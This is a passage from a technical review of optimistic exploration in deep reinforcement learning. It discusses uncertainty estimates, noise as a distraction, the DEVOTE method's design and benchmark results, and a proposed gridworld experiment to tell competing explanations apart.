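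Sparse rewards cause a further problem because they jump from zero to full size at the edge of the goal. Luis and colleagues typically still found uncertainty in one corner of Mountain Car's state space after longer training, and this jump probably caused it. Such persistent uncertainty gives an optimistic agent a bonus that does not fade with experience. This does little harm in Mountain Car, where the episode's main reward lies just past the edge. In reacher-hard, where the arm has to stay on a small target, the bonus could pull the arm towards the target's edge, though nobody has tested this.

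An experiment on the critic's targets gives the clearest evidence that poor uncertainty estimates hurt optimistic agents. EQR-SAC normally averages each target over 25 pairs of next states and actions. With a single pair, random variation stays in the quantiles, and the optimistic actor treats it as something to explore. The optimistic agent performed worse with a single pair in every task Luis and colleagues tried. On the cartpole task, learning sped up steadily as they added pairs.

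Luis and colleagues also investigated why EQR-SAC outperformed QR-MBPO. EQR-SAC stores five times as much simulated data, uses one model throughout each simulated run, and averages over next states in its critic loss. They gave QR-MBPO each of these features separately, and only the change to the critic loss brought its performance close to EQR-SAC's. Because every agent in this experiment trained on the mean objective, the result shows that better targets help an agent learn but doesn't show that they make optimism more useful.

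QR-MBPO's scores are evidence against a simple link between the accuracy of uncertainty estimates and the benefit of optimism. Its quantiles mix randomness in returns with uncertainty due to limited knowledge, yet it gained more from optimism on finger-spin than EQR-SAC did on any task. An inaccurate bonus can still lead an agent to a reward if it makes the agent try enough different things.

### Randomness as a distraction

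Suppose an agent knows it can either toss a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, or take a guaranteed payment of 0.6. The coin's expected value is 0.5, so the agent should take the payment. But the coin's return has a standard deviation of 0.5. An agent that adds one standard deviation of the return to the expected value scores the coin at 1 and tosses it forever, earning 0.1 less per toss on average than it would from the payment.

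Mavrin, Yao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* that randomness in the returns persists, so a naive bonus favours actions with more variable results. Sampling doesn't avoid this problem, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn against drawing a sample from each action's return distribution and taking the action with the highest sample. In the example, this rule would choose the coin half the time, however many times the agent had tossed it.

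An agent can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if it has several critics that each learn quantiles of the return. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the critics disagree about each quantile. For aleatoric uncertainty, they average each quantile over the critics and measure the spread of those averages. The coin and the door from earlier show how this works with two critics that each learn two quantiles.

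| | Critic A | Critic B | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Door | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, use the same separation to explore while avoiding noise. Their agent favours actions for which an optimistic value lies high within a pessimistic estimate of the return distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian and the agent uses the mean of its optimistic distribution, the score for an action is

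Φ(2β σ_E / σ_A)

where σ_E and σ_A are the epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations, β sets the degree of optimism, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. With Liu and colleagues' β of 3.2, an action with σ_E = 0.1 and σ_A = 0.5 scores 0.90. Doubling the noise lowers the score to 0.74, and so does halving the epistemic uncertainty.

The agent explores by shifting its usual action along the slope of the optimistic value, as Optimistic Actor-Critic does. In the published formula, the score mainly affects the length of this shift. Doubling the score from 0.5 to 1 makes the shift only about 1.7 times as long, so the correction for noise is milder than it would be if the length were proportional to the score.

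Liu and colleagues tested the method in GridChaos, where an agent in a square earns 100 for reaching a goal in the top right and nothing elsewhere. Random disturbances push the agent around, more strongly in some quarters of the square than in others. The table gives average returns over five runs per setting, so each run that reliably reaches the goal adds about 20 to the average. The comparison includes versions of SAC and Optimistic Actor-Critic whose critics learn a return distribution.

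| Where the noise is stronger | SAC | Optimistic Actor-Critic | OVD-Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal (five settings) | 16 | 24 | 56 |
| No noise (one setting) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Around the goal (four settings) | 5 | 20 | 30 |

OVD-Explorer's lead over plain optimism was largest when the noise was away from the goal, so that avoiding the noise also moved the agent toward the goal. Without noise, the two methods did about equally well. This is the pattern to expect if noise distracts an optimistic agent, but each average covers only five runs, so one extra success changes it by 20 points.

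Results on simulated robots are harder to attribute to noise. Optimistic Actor-Critic scored below SAC on four of five tasks with random disturbances added, but it also did so on four of five tasks without them. The policy was the only source of randomness in the second set, so something besides environmental noise must have lowered its scores there. OVD-Explorer beat SAC on average in both sets, though only by 423 to 408 in the noisy one.

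### DEVOTE and three ways to lose the signal

Most of the simulated robots in the earlier sections are nearly deterministic, so environmental noise can't explain much of their mixed results. In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues published DEVOTE, the model-free method described earlier that uses separate actors for exploring and exploiting. They designed it to address three failures they had found in neural networks that estimate the uncertainty of values.

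One failure is that the estimated uncertainty is too low away from the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained networks on a curve with data in only three narrow clusters. An ordinary ensemble gave low uncertainty between the clusters, where its predictions were wrong. So did a set of networks that each included a fixed random function, which training is supposed to cancel only where there are data. The random functions came from untrained networks and were almost straight lines over this range. Two points determine a straight line, so cancelling the functions at the clusters also cancelled them in the gaps.

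DEVOTE builds its random functions from 1,024 cosine waves with random frequencies. A length scale ℓ sets how far apart two points must be for their values to be nearly unrelated. In the ideal case of exact data at a single point, the uncertainty left at distance d, as a share of its original size, is

√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

This is 10% at a distance of ℓ/10 and 80% at a distance of ℓ. Likmeta, Sacco and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Actor-Critic*, had found the same collapse and proposed another remedy, which is to pick states and actions at random, including ones the agent has never visited, and train the uncertainty network to keep its earlier estimates for them.

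Diaz-Bone and colleagues report that the cosine functions made unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise on eight standard datasets. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, they averaged 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the usual random functions and 0.73 for an ordinary ensemble. However, the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of its errors better, with a correlation of 0.30 against 0.18 for the cosine functions. An accurate upper quantile would require both recognising where data are missing and predicting how wrong an estimate is.

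Another failure is that the random function leaks into the reward signal. If the critic is the sum of a trained network f and a fixed function g, then f in effect learns from the reward

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

If g rises from −0.5 to 0.5 in one step, the network is trained with an extra reward of about 1 for that step. These extra rewards cancel over a whole run, apart from the starting value of g, so they would do no harm if learning were exact. With approximate learning, they add noise to every update, and in a sparse-reward task the true reward is almost always zero.

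DEVOTE avoids this by training its reward critic, b, separately. If c is the network that learns to cancel g, then |g + c| measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and a third network, n, adds up the discounted unfamiliarity that the exploring actor can expect to reach later. The exploring actor, which collects all the data, maximises

b/S + β (|g + c| + n) − α log π(a|s)

averaged over eight random functions. S puts the reward critic on a standard scale, and β is 1 in every environment. The exploiting actor maximises b with the same bonus for randomness.

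Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this separation by estimating the values of a fixed, partly trained policy. On cartpole swing-up, the separation made the uncertainty estimates better at identifying unfamiliar states and tracking value errors. On the running cheetah, it did so only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

They also found that the agent explores better if n adds up absolute values instead of signed ones. Suppose a path passes through two unfamiliar states where g + c is 0.3 and −0.3. Before discounting, the signed values cancel, while the absolute values add up to 0.6. The signed version preserves a distribution over possible values, whereas the absolute version is a bonus for unfamiliar states. The absolute version explored better despite being the less faithful estimate of value uncertainty, which weakens the idea that optimism needs accurate uncertainty estimates.

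In the remaining failure, the networks stop adapting. Exploration keeps changing which region is unfamiliar, so the exploring actor has to keep learning new goals, and neural networks can gradually lose the ability to do that. DEVOTE periodically moves the weights of n and the exploring actor halfway towards new random values, but does not reset the reward critic. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent without these resets stayed in the part it had already explored, while an agent with them moved into the other corridor. The first agent failed to follow its uncertainty, so a better estimate of local uncertainty would not have helped by itself.

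### DEVOTE's results

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four methods, using five seeds per environment. SAC explores only through random actions. Random network distillation rewards an agent for reaching states where a trained network cannot yet match a fixed random one. This is much like DEVOTE with a single random function and no resets. Thompson sampling, the general method behind PSRL, picks one of several complete agents to follow in each episode in this comparison. The version of SOMBRL they tested uses uncertainty from a learned model as a bonus but trains its policy on real experience.

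The measure was the share of possible states the agent visited in three environments without rewards: DeepSea with a 50 × 50 grid, a spiral maze called PointMaze, and the running cheetah, where each combination of horizontal and vertical speed counted as a state.

| Method | DeepSea | PointMaze | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Random network distillation | Better than SAC | Failed | Better than SAC |
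| Thompson sampling | Little benefit | Good | Little benefit |
| SOMBRL | Better than SAC | Better than SAC | Better than SAC |
| DEVOTE | Equal to the best of the others | Best | Best |

Removing parts of DEVOTE had different effects in different environments, but separating the reward critic from the random function improved coverage in all of them. In PointMaze, the resets mattered most, because the agent must keep changing direction to follow the spiral. On the cheetah, the cosine functions and the way the method learns and passes back uncertainty mattered more. The type of random function made little difference in DeepSea, where each cell has its own input, so almost any random function can distinguish between them.

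In the other two environments, the agent can learn a useful skill from a dense reward but then get stuck by following it. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct path, and taking a detour lowers its reward at first. It receives 2,500 for reaching the goal. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earns reward for lifting a cube up to 15 cm, and a further 1,250 for bringing it to a target about 68 cm to one side. The lifting reward contains no information about where the target is.

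DEVOTE earned the highest return in both tasks and reached the goals sooner than the other methods. Random network distillation was the only other method to solve AntMaze, but on PickAndPlace it explored fewer cube positions than SAC did. Both tasks give frequent rewards but still need deliberate exploration. This supports judging a task by how likely the starting policy is to find the reward that matters.

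The results show that better-designed uncertainty signals can make exploration more reliable, but the evidence has limits. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale separately for each environment after a preliminary test of exploration, and the best value was 1 in PointMaze and 7.5 on the cheetah. They removed parts of the method only in the tests without rewards, so it is unclear which parts raised the returns in AntMaze and PickAndPlace. They also did not compare different degrees of optimism on a task where random actions are enough.

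### When an accurate estimate still wastes effort

Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.99, and an untried action has a 20% chance of being worth 1 and an 80% chance of being worth 0. These probabilities are correct, and one try reveals the untried action's value. Its 0.88 quantile is 1, so an optimistic agent tries it, which lowers the agent's expected return in that episode by 0.79. If the action turns out to be worth 1, the agent gains 0.01 in every later episode. Since the chance of this is 20%, the expected gain is 0.002 per later episode. The agent needs 395 later episodes to offset the expected loss, but the benchmark of Luis and colleagues lasts only 250.

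If the familiar action is worth 0.1 instead, trying the other one raises the average reward even in the first episode. The upper estimate is equally accurate in both cases, and the difference is how much reward the agent already earns. It may have reached that level through random actions, as SAC did on finger-spin and sparse cartpole swing-up.

Navigation tests by Likmeta and colleagues give some support to this explanation. They compared two versions of an algorithm that explore optimistically and represent uncertainty in the same way. In the first version, the critic evaluates the optimistic policy, while in the second it evaluates a separate policy that maximises the mean value estimate. The first version explored too much and learned more slowly on easier mazes, but its extra exploration helped on the hardest. However, because the two critics evaluate different policies, their uncertainty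 estimates may also have differed.

The same tests show that the quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. When Likmeta and colleagues made the reward sparse, SAC and Optimistic Actor-Critic solved only the easiest of the four mazes, while their method outperformed both on all four. Optimistic Actor-Critic's two critics learn from the same data and the same targets, so before the first reward, the difference between their estimates comes mostly from their random starting weights.

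### An experiment to separate the explanations

A gridworld would allow a direct test, because the posterior over its transitions and rewards can have an exact formula, as in the work of Ma and Lee. The experimenter would draw each test environment from the agent's own prior, which guarantees that the posterior is correct. The agent would then draw 1,000 environments from the posterior and calculate the current policy's value in each to get accurate quantiles of that value. With 175 cells, as in the seven rooms described earlier, this takes a few billion arithmetic operations, or seconds on an ordinary computer.

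Each of four agents would act on a different value estimate: the accurate median, the accurate 0.88 quantile, EQR's median or EQR's 0.88 quantile. All four would take the same share of random actions. In an easy condition, the starting policy would reach the reward in about half of all episodes; in a hard condition, it would do so in about one in 10,000. The two explanations predict different results for this experiment.

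| If optimism fails because | Easy condition | Hard condition |
|---|---|---|
| The upper estimate is wrong | Only EQR's 0.88 quantile does worse than its median | The accurate 0.88 quantile clearly beats EQR's |
| Random actions already find the reward | Both 0.88 quantiles do worse than their medians | Both 0.88 quantiles do better than their medians |

Both explanations could be partly right. The accurate 0.88 quantile would then do worse than its median in the easy condition, but by a smaller margin than EQR's does. Detecting such differences requires many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 70% requires about 93 runs per agent, whereas most of the studies above used five or ten.

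The experimenter could then add errors of known size to the accurate quantiles, and separately add random outcomes to the environment. If small errors removed the benefit of optimism in the hard condition, better uncertainty estimates would be the priority for robot tasks. If the benefit remained despite large errors, as QR-MBPO's finger-spin score suggests it can, recognising when the agent no longer needs to explore would matter more.
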